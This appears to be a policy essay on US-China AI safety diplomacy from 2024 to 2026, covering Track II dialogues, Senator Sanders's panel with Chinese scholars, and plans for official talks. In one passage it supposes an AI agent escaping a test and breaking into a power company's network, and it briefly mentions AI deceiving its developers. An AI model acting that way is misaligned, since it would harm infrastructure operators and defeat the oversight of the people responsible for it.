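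The scientists then presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Separately, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had signed the statement, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Chen publicly spoke of a "beneficial, safe, and fair" future for AI, using the same three adjectives as China's readout from Geneva the year before. He may have been more specific in private.

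A smaller workshop in Shanghai that month covered how countries could warn one another and coordinate in an AI crisis. Concordia ran it with Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes, including CISS. At the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in 2026, signatories warned that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

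### The digital economy dialogue in Beijing

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing from October 28 to 31, 2025. Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led 16 Chinese delegates, and Dennis Blair of the University of North Carolina led eight Americans. Many of the Chinese delegates came from universities or from trade bodies for chips and electronics. Xiao Qian and her Tsinghua colleague Liang Zheng, who works on AI governance, also attended. The Americans included investors, a technology lobbyist, an insurance executive and a Stanford researcher. Neither delegate list includes anyone from a company that builds the most advanced AI models.

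The delegates nonetheless agreed on fairly detailed proposals, which they published in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). On AI, they asked the two governments to:

- agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure;
- start official talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on testing methods whose results the other side can use;
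- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts, shielded from political pressure;
- promote red lines together at the UN and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks;
- support joint research in less sensitive fields, such as healthcare, and discuss rules for the data that developers use to train AI.

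The delegates thought compatible tests were a more realistic near-term aim than identical standards. For example, laboratories in both countries could test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent. They could use different questions and keep them secret, but agree on what counts as useful help and how to report it. An American official could then interpret a Chinese result without adopting China's rules, which also cover political content.

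A ban on attacking data centers would be harder to agree on. Each government would have to give up a way of slowing the other's AI in a crisis, and investigators often struggle to prove who carried out a cyberattack. The delegates did not explain how either country would check that the other was keeping its promise.

The delegates called official contacts "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained". They wanted governments to connect unofficial talks to official ones in 2026 and to put more technical experts on their delegations. People who attend unofficial talks have an interest in recommending more of them, but these recommendations were well timed. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, during the dialogue and postponed several trade measures, and the delegates expected more high-level meetings the next year.

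The same document calls for replacing broad American chip restrictions with permits for chips that have no national security implications. When Chinese officials brought up chips in Geneva, some Americans accused them of changing the subject. In Beijing, American delegates who had no government instructions agreed that the two countries should discuss both chips and AI safety.

### Too many diplomats

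A few weeks after Geneva, Xu and Sun Chenghao of CISS had argued in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) that most participants in unofficial AI talks were foreign policy and military specialists, who tended to reduce the subject to geopolitics and national security. Concordia had found the same pattern in its database, but Xu and Sun list Concordia's work among their sources, so the two findings are not really independent.

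They expected scientists and company staff to help for three reasons. Both groups understand the technology well enough to identify problems and propose remedies. Scientists could make the discussion less political, for example by working together on test procedures. Companies know how their models behave and would have to apply most of the safeguards. The last reason seems the strongest, because someone who has run a test for deception can say how often it misses a deceptive model. A retired ambassador could agree that developers should run such tests but would be less likely to know this.

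The second reason is weaker. Xu and Sun expected academic experts to concentrate on technical matters and avoid alarmism about existential risk, but a month later Andrew Yao told the World AI Conference that without action "we are going to be eliminated". He may be right, but diplomats can't assume that scientists will calm the discussion.

Technical participants also have limits. Company staff cannot reveal trade secrets to a competitor. Scientists often don't know what their governments would accept, though former diplomats may have a fair idea. Talks about banning attacks on data centers would also need people who understand military planning.

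### Davos and Munich

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences rejected the idea that the US and China were fighting a "tech war". He said they should "reestablish government-to-government and people-to-people talks" on regulating AI and limiting the harm it does, according to Capital FM (2026). The Beijing delegates had made a similar request three months earlier.

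US Senator Christopher Coons, a Democrat on the same panel, shared some of that concern. According to China Daily, he called AI the most pressing issue between the two countries and warned that their militaries had too few lines of communication.

Fu Ying attended the Munich Security Conference three weeks later. Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance at the Paris AI Summit* (2025) records her saying in Paris the year before that AI safety governance should rise above geopolitical interference and that China was willing to work with other countries on it. According to China Policy's *Fu Ying on the 2026 Munich Security Conference* (2026), she found Secretary of State Marco Rubio far more courteous to the Europeans than Vance had been in 2025, but thought his policy message was essentially the same.

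## Senator Sanders's panel of April 2026 and three views of its Chinese speakers

On April 29, 2026, two weeks before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a public discussion at the US Capitol on whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, joined him in person. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi appeared by video from China. The discussion lasted about 75 minutes and anyone could watch it online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The people in the room were mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

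Unlike participants in the closed unofficial talks of previous years, the panel's speakers drafted no joint text and had to explain AI risk to the public a few minutes at a time. Sanders was also promoting a bill he had proposed a month earlier with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would impose a federal ban on building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed broader rules. Many critics treated the panel as part of the campaign for the bill, although neither Chinese speaker mentioned data centers.

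### What the speakers said

Tegmark and Krueger made the most alarming claims. Tegmark thought the risk that AI would end civilization was much higher than 20 percent if its development continued without regulation. Krueger put the risk above 50 percent if nobody acted, according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

Zeng agreed that the best-known warnings were not exaggerated. He said nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could be kept from causing a catastrophe, or a practical method for doing so. He, Xue and Tegmark had all backed a statement calling for a halt to its development. Zeng thought people could lose control by handing decisions to an AI system or because the system worked too fast for them to notice a danger. He also worried about today's systems,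 because companies encourage people to believe that the systems understand them. His institute had sorted the dangers of AI into 94 classes and found a human precedent for each, which he took to mean that AI learns its bad behavior from data about people.

His argument that no AI can be completely safe was weaker. He based it on proofs by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing that no single method can settle every mathematical question. Their results rule out a test that works for every possible program, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program. Zeng was more hopeful than Krueger, who had compared humanity's future to that of the species people have driven extinct. Zeng said that if people learned to treat other animals better, they might manage to build a "super altruistic" AI that would treat people well.

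Sanders never asked Xue whether AI could wipe out humanity, and Xue did not offer a view. Broadband Breakfast reports that all four panelists thought the warnings were not overstated, but in the transcript only the other three said so. Xue talked about governments, calling international efforts on AI fragmented and blaming the speed of the technology, uncertainty about the risks, and the rivalry between the major AI countries.

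When Sanders asked what China was doing, Xue said it preferred to issue imperfect rules quickly and correct them later. He said officials try to identify risks together with companies, and avoid heavy punishment unless there is a clear danger to the public. He admitted the system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". He also called the US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative", because the next breakthrough could come from anywhere. He proposed "safe zones" where scientists from both countries could develop safety standards and technical protocols, and wanted the two governments to help poorer countries get access to AI.

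A week later I-AIIG, the Tsinghua institute that Xue runs, published an account that made the event sound more like diplomacy. According to the account, the four scholars issued a "joint warning" and agreed that countries should treat AI governance as a "global public good", a phrase that does not appear in the transcript. The institute also reported that Xue had proposed mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, which is more specific than anything he said. It left out Zeng's call to stop superintelligence, his disagreement with Krueger and Xue's remark about weaknesses in China's rules. A press office may just have tidied up Xue's notes. Still, an American who read only this account would have thought Xue and Zeng kept closer to official language than they did.

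### The objections and Sanders's answer

Much of the criticism came before anyone had spoken, so those critics were judging the guests by the jobs they held. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who helps lead the administration's AI policy, accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. According to Domino Theory, he also compared the panel to taking economic advice from Hugo Chávez, the late socialist president of Venezuela.

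Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, pointed out that Beijing had just blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus and stopped Manus's founders from leaving China during the review. He objected to giving China a say in American AI policy while it shut American companies out of its AI industry. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, told Fox News that he found Sanders's concerns overstated but respected them, and that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries" in discussing them. On the day of the event, Representative Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a communist and "a threat to national security", in remarks quoted by the left-wing blog Crooks and Liars (2026).

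Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports Sanders's answer that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading American scientists could sit down with leading Chinese ones. The comparison is imperfect because Trump would be bargaining with Xi, while Sanders was presenting Chinese guests to people who help write American law. However, neither guest told Americans what their laws should be.

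Two weeks later, Bessent said that American and Chinese delegations were discussing AI "guardrails" in Beijing, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He thought Beijing was interested because the United States was ahead. Since he did not object to talking with China about AI, his objection to the panel was presumably to anything that might slow American companies down.

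### Voices of the state

The critics described the two men differently. Fox News called them "officials", while a Washington Post editorial that attacked Sanders's approach called them "academics". Senator Tom Cotton called them "Chinese government affiliates" in Cotton (2026), a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on the building of American AI infrastructure. Sanders had disclosed their ties when he introduced them, saying that both sat on the science ministry's expert committee.

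The strongest argument that they speak for the state doesn't rely on secret orders. A ministry appointed both men to its committee, and both work for state institutions that the Party supervises. Experts who disagree with an official conclusion may also keep quiet in public, as some did after the 1999 embassy bombing. The government can therefore get a useful message to Americans by making it easy for some sincere scholars to accept foreign invitations and hard for others. If Zeng already worries about superintelligence, for example, the government doesn't need to tell him to say so.

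Xue's remarks at the Capitol fit this account. He defended China's rules and dismissed talk of a race, much as Zhao Hai had dismissed talk of a "tech war" at Davos. China's 2024 UN resolution was about helping poorer countries with AI. But expert committees at the science ministry had helped shape the language of Chinese policy, so Xue may have sounded like the government partly because it had adopted language from experts like him.

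Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) makes the most detailed case, listing years of appearances by both men in Chinese state media. In 2022 Zeng wrote an article for China Daily that repeated Xi's slogan about a "shared future for mankind". In 2025 Xue told CGTN that American chip restrictions had pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Both men are evidently willing to put Beijing's case to foreigners. However, the Party controls nearly all of China's news media, so a scholar who writes for the press at home can hardly avoid state outlets.

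The institute also got some facts about Xue wrong. It claimed that he argued against export controls again at the Capitol, but he didn't mention them there. It also claimed that the CGTN interview took place less than three months before the panel, but the gap was fourteen months. According to Domino Theory, the report's author used to be Bessent's chief speechwriter. Cotton relied on the report in his letter and added that Tsinghua hosts defense laboratories. The laboratories are a good reason for caution about joint technical projects with the university, but weak evidence that anyone gives instructions to its public policy professors.

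Beijing also has a motive for wanting America to stop building data centers. Joe Grogan, a former Trump adviser, argues in Townhall's *Sanders Invites China’s AI Czars to Washington* (2026) that China would then start setting the rules, because data centers support military planning and intelligence as well as chatbots. Some Democrats shared the worry about the bill, including Senator Mark Warner, who called it "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defense company Palantir, said China was "desperate to use the left" to hold America back, as Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*.

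Zeng wanted everyone, including China, to stop pursuing superintelligence. Even so, American companies would lose more than Chinese ones from a halt that both countries observed, because they are ahead and more likely to build it first. They would lose much more if China secretly broke the agreement. Beijing therefore has a real motive to promote a halt, but that doesn't show it was behind what the speakers said. Tegmark and Krueger, who hold no Chinese government posts, also wanted to stop the race to superintelligence.

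The evidence of covert Chinese influence is stronger elsewhere. In June, OpenAI banned accounts that had posed as Americans and complained online about data centers' use of electricity. A private Chinese company had probably run them for provincial government clients, but they had little effect, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). In *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026), Samm Sacks, a scholar of US–China technology policy, says Chinese state media usually exploit arguments that Americans are already having. The article also reports that a group backed by American technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a threat. Nobody has connected the banned accounts to Xue or Zeng, who spoke under their own names.

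### Scientists speaking for themselves

Zeng better supports the view that the two men speak for themselves. In 2023 he warned the UN Security Council about letting AI control nuclear weapons, and that October he signed the Ditchley statement, more than two years before Sanders proposed his bill. Many Western researchers share his fears about loss of control. It also seems unlikely that a ministry drafted his remarks at the Capitol, which moved from a Ming dynasty philosopher to the moral education of superintelligence.

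Zeng's opinion can be old and sincere and still suit the Chinese government. Officials may have promoted him partly because they liked what he was already saying, or left him alone because it did them no harm. The dates make it unlikely that he invented his fears to help Sanders, but they don't explain why he has remained free to express them abroad.

Both men also asked for restraint from China, at least by implication, since a halt to superintelligence would bind Chinese developers too. According to Fox News, Zeng had told TIME that China, like the rest of the world, needed compulsory safety and ethics rules. At the Capitol, he said scientists had to stay independent and tell the truth "not from the perspective of benefit".

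Neither Xue nor Zeng criticized a particular Chinese policy, agency or company. A minister could have made Xue's remark about weaknesses "here and there" without getting into trouble. When Sanders asked what history could teach about cooperation, Zeng first returned to an earlier question about children to describe new Chinese rules on humanlike chatbots that ten ministries had jointly issued. His answer was relevant, but a government spokesman might have done the same. By contrast, Tegmark and Krueger complained that the US government had done almost nothing.

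Xue and Zeng may have avoided criticizing Chinese policy because they agree with most of it, because criticism would have harmed them, or because nobody pressed them. Sanders did not ask them whether the Party's own use of AI worried them, or whether Chinese companies should stop trying to build superintelligence. Either question would have tested their independence better than the ones he asked.

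The word "scientist" also suits Zeng better than Xue, who studies how governments manage technology and chairs a committee that advises the Chinese government. It may not be possible to say whether Xue described China's rules as a scholar or as an adviser.

### Intermediaries

Xue and Zeng may instead be intermediaries who carry ideas between foreigners and Chinese officials and influence policy but cannot promise anything. This would explain why they defend Chinese rules, some of which they may have helped to shape, and why they share the fears of the Western researchers they keep meeting. Sanders introduced Xue as both a senior fellow at Brookings and the chairman of the ministry's committee. Fox News, citing TIME, reported that the safety body Xue helped to found was meant to "bridge" the gap between technical experts and policymakers.

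Xue told the panel that China had started with the committee's principles, which he and Zeng worked on, then passed general laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity, and then issued narrower rules on products such as generative AI. This order is not quite right, since the Cybersecurity Law first took effect in 2017, two years before the committee existed. The principles may also have had little influence on the laws that followed them.

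Americans do similar work. In the week before the panel, a group from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, visited Shanghai and Beijing. The group concluded that there was a basis for a structured dialogue on AI, according to the institute's *Ahead of Beijing*. The visitors could tell people in Washington what they had heard, just as Xue and Zeng could in Beijing. But a Chinese expert who annoys officials at home probably risks more than an American does.

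The word "intermediary" fits almost anyone who knows people on both sides, so it is informative only if someone can say what the person passed on, to whom, and whether anybody listened. The Sanders panel provides little evidence of this. It was livestreamed and hosted by a senator whom the Treasury secretary had just attacked, so it would have been an odd way for Beijing to send the administration a message. Xue and Zeng may have written about it for Chinese officials afterwards, but outsiders can't read any such reports.

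The panel's effect is easier to see in Washington. On May 11, Sanders cited it in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He urged Trump and Xi to let top scientists share technical information and draw up red lines, and to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence.

### Whether the warnings are true

Whether an expert speaks for the government doesn't settle whether the expert is right about a danger. Zeng claims that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence safe, and other researchers can examine that claim without asking who appointed him. Krueger told the panel that he had recently asked the guests at a workshop who thought researchers could reliably detect whether an AI system was thinking of turning against people, and nobody raised a hand. The guests at a workshop on an unsolved problem are not a neutral sample, but readers can weigh their answer without having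 to trust a Chinese adviser.

A speaker's interests matter more when the audience can't check the claim. Xue said China's rules had supported AI development "in a balanced way". Whether that is true depends on how officials enforce the rules, which Xue knows much more about than his American listeners, and he has reasons to describe it favorably. His comment about the race was partly a prediction about where breakthroughs will come from and partly an attempt to change how Americans think about China. His ties are a good reason to discount both statements somewhat, but they don't affect whether a model can deceive its developers.

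Sobolik took Sanders's concerns seriously but objected to the guests. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and tries to interest conservatives in AI safety, told Axios that Washington should talk to China about AI "from a position of strength" (*Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China*). A person could believe everything Zeng said about superintelligence and still agree with Steinhauser, because accepting the warnings leaves open what America should do about them.

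### Where the views part

Nobody seriously disputes which posts Xue and Zeng hold, and even their harshest critics did not claim that the two could have made a commitment on China's behalf at the Capitol. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether such appointments come with instructions from the government, whether these experts ever contradict official policy in public, and whether their advice changes policy.

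If Xue and Zeng are voices of the state, their committee seats should oblige them to say certain things abroad, or at least come with a clear understanding of what to leave out. If they speak for themselves, the ministry wants their advice at home and mostly ignores their foreign appearances. If they are intermediaries, they might receive a request before one trip and none before the next. A written instruction or a former committee member's account would help a great deal in choosing between these views, but nobody has published either for the Capitol event.

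One clear public contradiction of Beijing's policy would make it difficult to call an expert a mouthpiece. Zeng's call to stop superintelligence counts as one only if Beijing had already decided to build superintelligence or refused to limit it. Silence is harder to interpret, because it can reflect agreement, fear or lack of interest. Cases in which an expert took a public position and the government then chose a different one are the most useful, because outsiders could see whether the expert repeated the original view, dropped the subject or began to defend the government's choice.

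Neither man can commit China, but if their advice sometimes changes policy, Americans have good reason to argue with them in detail, because a persuasive argument might reach a ministry. If it never does, they are just well-connected academics with impressive titles. The best evidence of influence would be a ministry adopting an expert's public proposal that no agency had suggested before, with enough of its unusual details to make coincidence unlikely.

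## Official talks agreed in Beijing, May to August 2026

When Trump visited Xi in Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the two leaders agreed to restart official talks on AI. They announced no date, agenda or lead agency, and there is no record of a meeting before September.

Trade and finance officials prepared the agreement. A week before the summit, the Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering putting AI on the agenda. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading for the United States, and Beijing had not yet chosen his counterpart, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). Just before the summit, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade talks with the United States, in South Korea. Vice Finance Minister Liao Min also attended, according to Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks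 ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, and Sheehan mentions reports that Liao helped set up the AI talks. Diplomats and White House national security staff had led the Geneva meeting in 2024, but the new talks grew out of tariff negotiations.

### What each government announced

China announced the agreement on May 19, when the state broadcaster CCTV asked about it at a Foreign Ministry briefing. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had held constructive exchanges and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (ministry transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*). He did not say what the dialogue would cover, when it would start or who would represent China.

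The White House's fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), doesn't mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment. Asia Society takes the contrast with Beijing's announcement as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready for the talks. A simpler explanation is that the White House wrote the fact sheet for "American workers, farmers, and industry", as its full title says. Bessent openly called the AI talks one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

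Trump was less definite. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that he wanted some, but that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". He seemed more interested in America's lead over China and in AI companies building their own power plants. The transcript is in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

The summit also eased the dispute over chips that had strained the Geneva talks. The United States loosened some export controls on AI chips, and China suspended its controls on rare earths until November 2026, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Lawder reports that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals and that they were a matter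 for the Commerce Department. As head of the American delegation, he might therefore have little to tell Chinese officials if they raised chips in the AI talks.

### What the talks were for

Bessent wanted the two governments to agree on "best practices" for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. He was reacting partly to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix the weaknesses in their software. Bessent also said the United States would write its practices and values into the protocol and then spread them to the world.

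Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, described a much broader subject. Zhao (2026) reported in *Head-of-state interactions offer 'irreplaceable strategic guidance' for US-China ties* that Xie told Newsweek the world did not want an "Iron Curtain" in AI or attempts at "technological enclosure". "Technological enclosure" was probably a complaint about export controls. Xie also said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", which AI Safety in China took as a hint that Beijing would discuss other safety problems too. His remarks would allow talks on chips, loss of control or almost anything else, and Guo's announcement a week later did not narrow the subject.

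Neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can break into banks, but Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors could demand more of China than of the United States. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and a company cannot take back a model that a criminal has already copied. The strongest American models mostly stay on their companies' own servers. An agreement could therefore require Chinese companies to stop publishing their best models, while American companies would mainly have to guard against theft and misuse.

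By July, Washington was considering restricting American companies' use of open-weight Chinese models, and Chinese authorities were considering limiting foreign access to China's most powerful models, according to Chen (2026), in *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*. But in a speech that month, Xi presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI (Quartz, 2026). The two governments may have been closer on restricting Chinese models than their public statements suggested.

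### What Chinese experts proposed

Several Chinese experts published proposals for the talks in the week of the summit. The proposals overlapped with Bessent's aim of preventing misuse by terrorists and criminals, but all of them went beyond it.

Xiao Qian of CISS had the most practical suggestions. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao (2026) objected to describing relations between the two countries as a race. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and wanted them to work on a few narrow problems:

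- Specialists could compare methods for testing the safety of AI models.
- Officials could rehearse their response to an AI emergency, either together or in parallel.
- The two sides could agree on terms and on ways of describing risks.
- Each government could have a way to contact the other about an AI incident.

Her main reason for the last proposal was that a government might mistake a malfunction for an attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, for example, Chinese investigators could see that the intrusion came from the United States but not whether anyone had ordered it. A quick message from Washington explaining the accident could prevent retaliation if Beijing believed it. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so the channel would work better if the two sides had already agreed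 on what evidence to provide.

Xiao was also careful about whom she criticized. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she wrote that China had "repeatedly demonstrated" its openness to dialogue and that Washington needed to change its mindset, but she didn't ask Beijing for a comparable change. This was close to Xie's message, and an American who read only this article could have thought she spoke for the Chinese government. But she later complained in print that Beijing had not set out a clear agenda, so she was evidently free to criticize it more openly once the summit was over.

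Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to extend the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, partly by taking it to the United Nations. The more detailed rules he had in mind would require military officers and nuclear specialists, whom a treasury secretary would not normally bring to a meeting. Sun also proposed talks about terrorism, deepfakes, jobs, climate change, public health and AI agents that escape control. His list was much longer than Xiao's, which suggests that nobody had given the two colleagues a common script for the agenda.

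Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai, paid more attention to the terms of cooperation. She set out three principles:

- **Reciprocity:** Both countries should share what they know about safety incidents, model testing and deepfake detection. China would not accept "being folded passively" into systems of review that the United States had designed alone.
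- **Bounded scope:** The talks should concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command. Governments should not use AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers.
- **Openness:** Poorer countries should have a part in governing AI, rather than leaving it to a few technological powers.

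Her first principle conflicts with Bessent's hope of spreading American practices, which he described on the day her article appeared. The second is less restrictive than it sounds, since her list of serious dangers covers most of what AI safety researchers worry about. This principle mainly protects things that China's technology companies need. The third repeats Beijing's usual position and is hard to apply to a meeting between two governments, though they could publish any test methods they agreed on. Her center was positive about the summit's result. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the summit with helping to make the discussion of AI more pragmatic.

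The essay on loss of control from CICIR, the think tank with reported links to the Ministry of State Security, was mostly about why talks were necessary. It cited Mythos and the International AI Safety Report, a survey by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, as evidence that AI was advancing quickly. Xiao relied on the same survey for her warnings about cyberattacks and biological weapons. So their agreement is partly a sign that Chinese experts read the same international research as Americans.

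On May 13, before Trump and Xi began their formal talks, CICIR wrote in its essay that the two countries needed "constructive strategic stability". Four days later the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". CICIR probably knew the wording that Chinese officials were preparing, although the phrase may already have been circulating in Beijing. If so, that would be good evidence that CICIR understood the government's line on relations with Washington, but much weaker evidence that the government shared the institute's fear of losing control of AI, since the White House did not mention the subject.

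### No talks by mid-July

Bessent said in May that the talks could start "within the next four to eight weeks", which meant mid-July at the latest. On July 21 five people familiar with the plans told Chen that the talks would take place in September, probably before Xi's visit to Washington on September 24. Bessent would lead the Americans, but the governments had not settled the location, the agenda or the other participants. Chinese officials had not chosen a delegation eleven weeks after the first press reports, and they expected to deliberate for another month.

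The evidence suggests that the two governments held no quiet AI talks in the meantime. Chen described the September meeting as the first official AI dialogue under Trump. China's commerce ministry also called the AI discussion at that month's trade talks a "first dialogue", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade* reports that Bessent and He had last met in person in South Korea in May. Their trade teams held a video call in late July, according to China Daily's *China, US hold video talks on economic, trade issues* (2026). AI may have come up on the call, but the commerce ministry evidently did not count that as a dialogue.

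Between May and late July, Beijing said nothing more in public about the planned talks, though it continued to talk about AI in general. On June 5 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that AI was "not the exclusive domain of major countries" and promoted a conference to be held in Shanghai in July, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). That message made it slightly awkward to publicize private talks between the two biggest AI powers.

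One of Chen's sources said that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones. After Geneva, American officials had complained that the Chinese had turned a discussion of risk into a political one. Analysts told Chen that Beijing's priorities included Mythos, how Washington would control the release of future models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. The last two are partly technical, but engineers could not answer them because they also concern what the American government intends to do. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to settle little beyond basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

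### Which Chinese agency suits which subject

Sheehan published his guide to China's AI bureaucracy soon after the summit, while both governments were still deciding whom to send. He points out that Washington cannot simply pick its counterparts, because China will choose its own delegation and have opinions about the American one. His recommendations depend on what the two sides decide to discuss.

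| Subject | Best counterpart, according to Sheehan | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing and standards for advanced models | Cyberspace Administration and its technical bodies | They write and enforce the binding rules |
| AI policy as a whole | National Development and Reform Commission | It coordinates AI policy among the ministries |
| Where the science is heading and its long-term effects | Ministry of Science and Technology | It advises the leadership on science |
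| Industrial uses and their standards | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Bodies under it set standards and certify products |
| International rules | Foreign Ministry and the Party's foreign affairs commission | They handle AI diplomacy |

He Lifeng was the obvious counterpart for Bessent, since the two men already negotiated over trade. He belongs to the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders, and could take a proposal to people with the power to accept it. He also has close ties to the planning commission. He helped lead it from 2014 to 2022, partly as chair, and his protégé Zheng Shanjie runs it now.

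This is one reason Sheehan considers the planning commission a logical choice to lead the delegation. Since mid-2023 it has also been the second agency listed on China's main AI regulations, and it runs the national plan to spread AI through the economy. Premier Li Qiang and Ding Xuexiang, another member of the Politburo Standing Committee, rank above it. Sheehan says he doesn't know how these connections work in practice, but thinks they would probably help.

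Asia Society describes the commission as mainly concerned with data centers and industrial policy, with little technical knowledge of the safety of advanced models. A delegation under the commission could have excellent access to China's leaders and still need someone else to explain what makes a model dangerous. Running the AI talks through He and Bessent also ties them to the trade relationship. This gives the two sides regular occasions to meet, but a new tariff dispute could put the AI talks on hold.

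The Cyberspace Administration is the better choice for a discussion about testing. Over the past two years it has expanded its focus from political content to include cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. In September 2025 two bodies under its guidance, a standards committee and the national cyber emergency center, published version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies a long list of risks, including loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The standards committee is now turning the framework into technical standards and has set up a working group on AI safety that Sheehan expects to become important.

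But the Cyberspace Administration deals mainly with domestic and Party matters, and as far as Sheehan knows, it has little experience of technical talks with foreign officials. He would have it lead a working group, with another agency in charge of the delegation. Sheehan also says that the people best able to talk to Americans often lack power. Foreign Ministry diplomats, for example, meet Americans all the time but cannot tell the regulator what to test.

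Sheehan thinks that the most important safety measures will be domestic for now, and that a promise by either government to adopt a rule is unlikely to make the other adopt it too. He would use the talks to share good ways of testing models for dangers that cross borders. A fairly junior Chinese specialist could still be a useful counterpart for that purpose, because an official can explain a test without having the power to require it.

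### Two divided governments

Asia Society argues that neither country has an institution that could put an AI agreement into practice. Such an institution would need to test advanced models, understand national security, weigh the effects on industry, deal with foreigners and reach the country's leaders, but in both countries different bodies do these jobs. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap", the phrase Xiao also used, and warns that the two presidents' support may produce "a channel rather than a process".

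In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows the most about testing. The leading American companies voluntarily let it examine their models, but it cannot block a release. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office also wanted a say over advanced models. An executive order in June encouraged but did not require companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before release, and it dealt mainly with hacking.

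No Chinese institution is clearly empowered to evaluate advanced models. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT can test them, but neither can decide what the government should do about the results. They also don't appear to have the close links with security agencies needed for tests involving secret information. The Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, but Asia Society does not regard it as a specialist in extreme risks.

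If CAISI discovered that a new Chinese open-weight model gives useful help with making a nerve agent, the Shanghai laboratory could repeat the test but could not order the company to withdraw the model. The regulator could give that order but might want the laboratory to confirm the finding first. American diplomats would probably contact the Foreign Ministry, which has no authority over the laboratory or the regulator. Meanwhile, people would be downloading the model. A Chinese official who found a similar problem with an American model would have no easier time in Washington, because CAISI could only ask the company to act.

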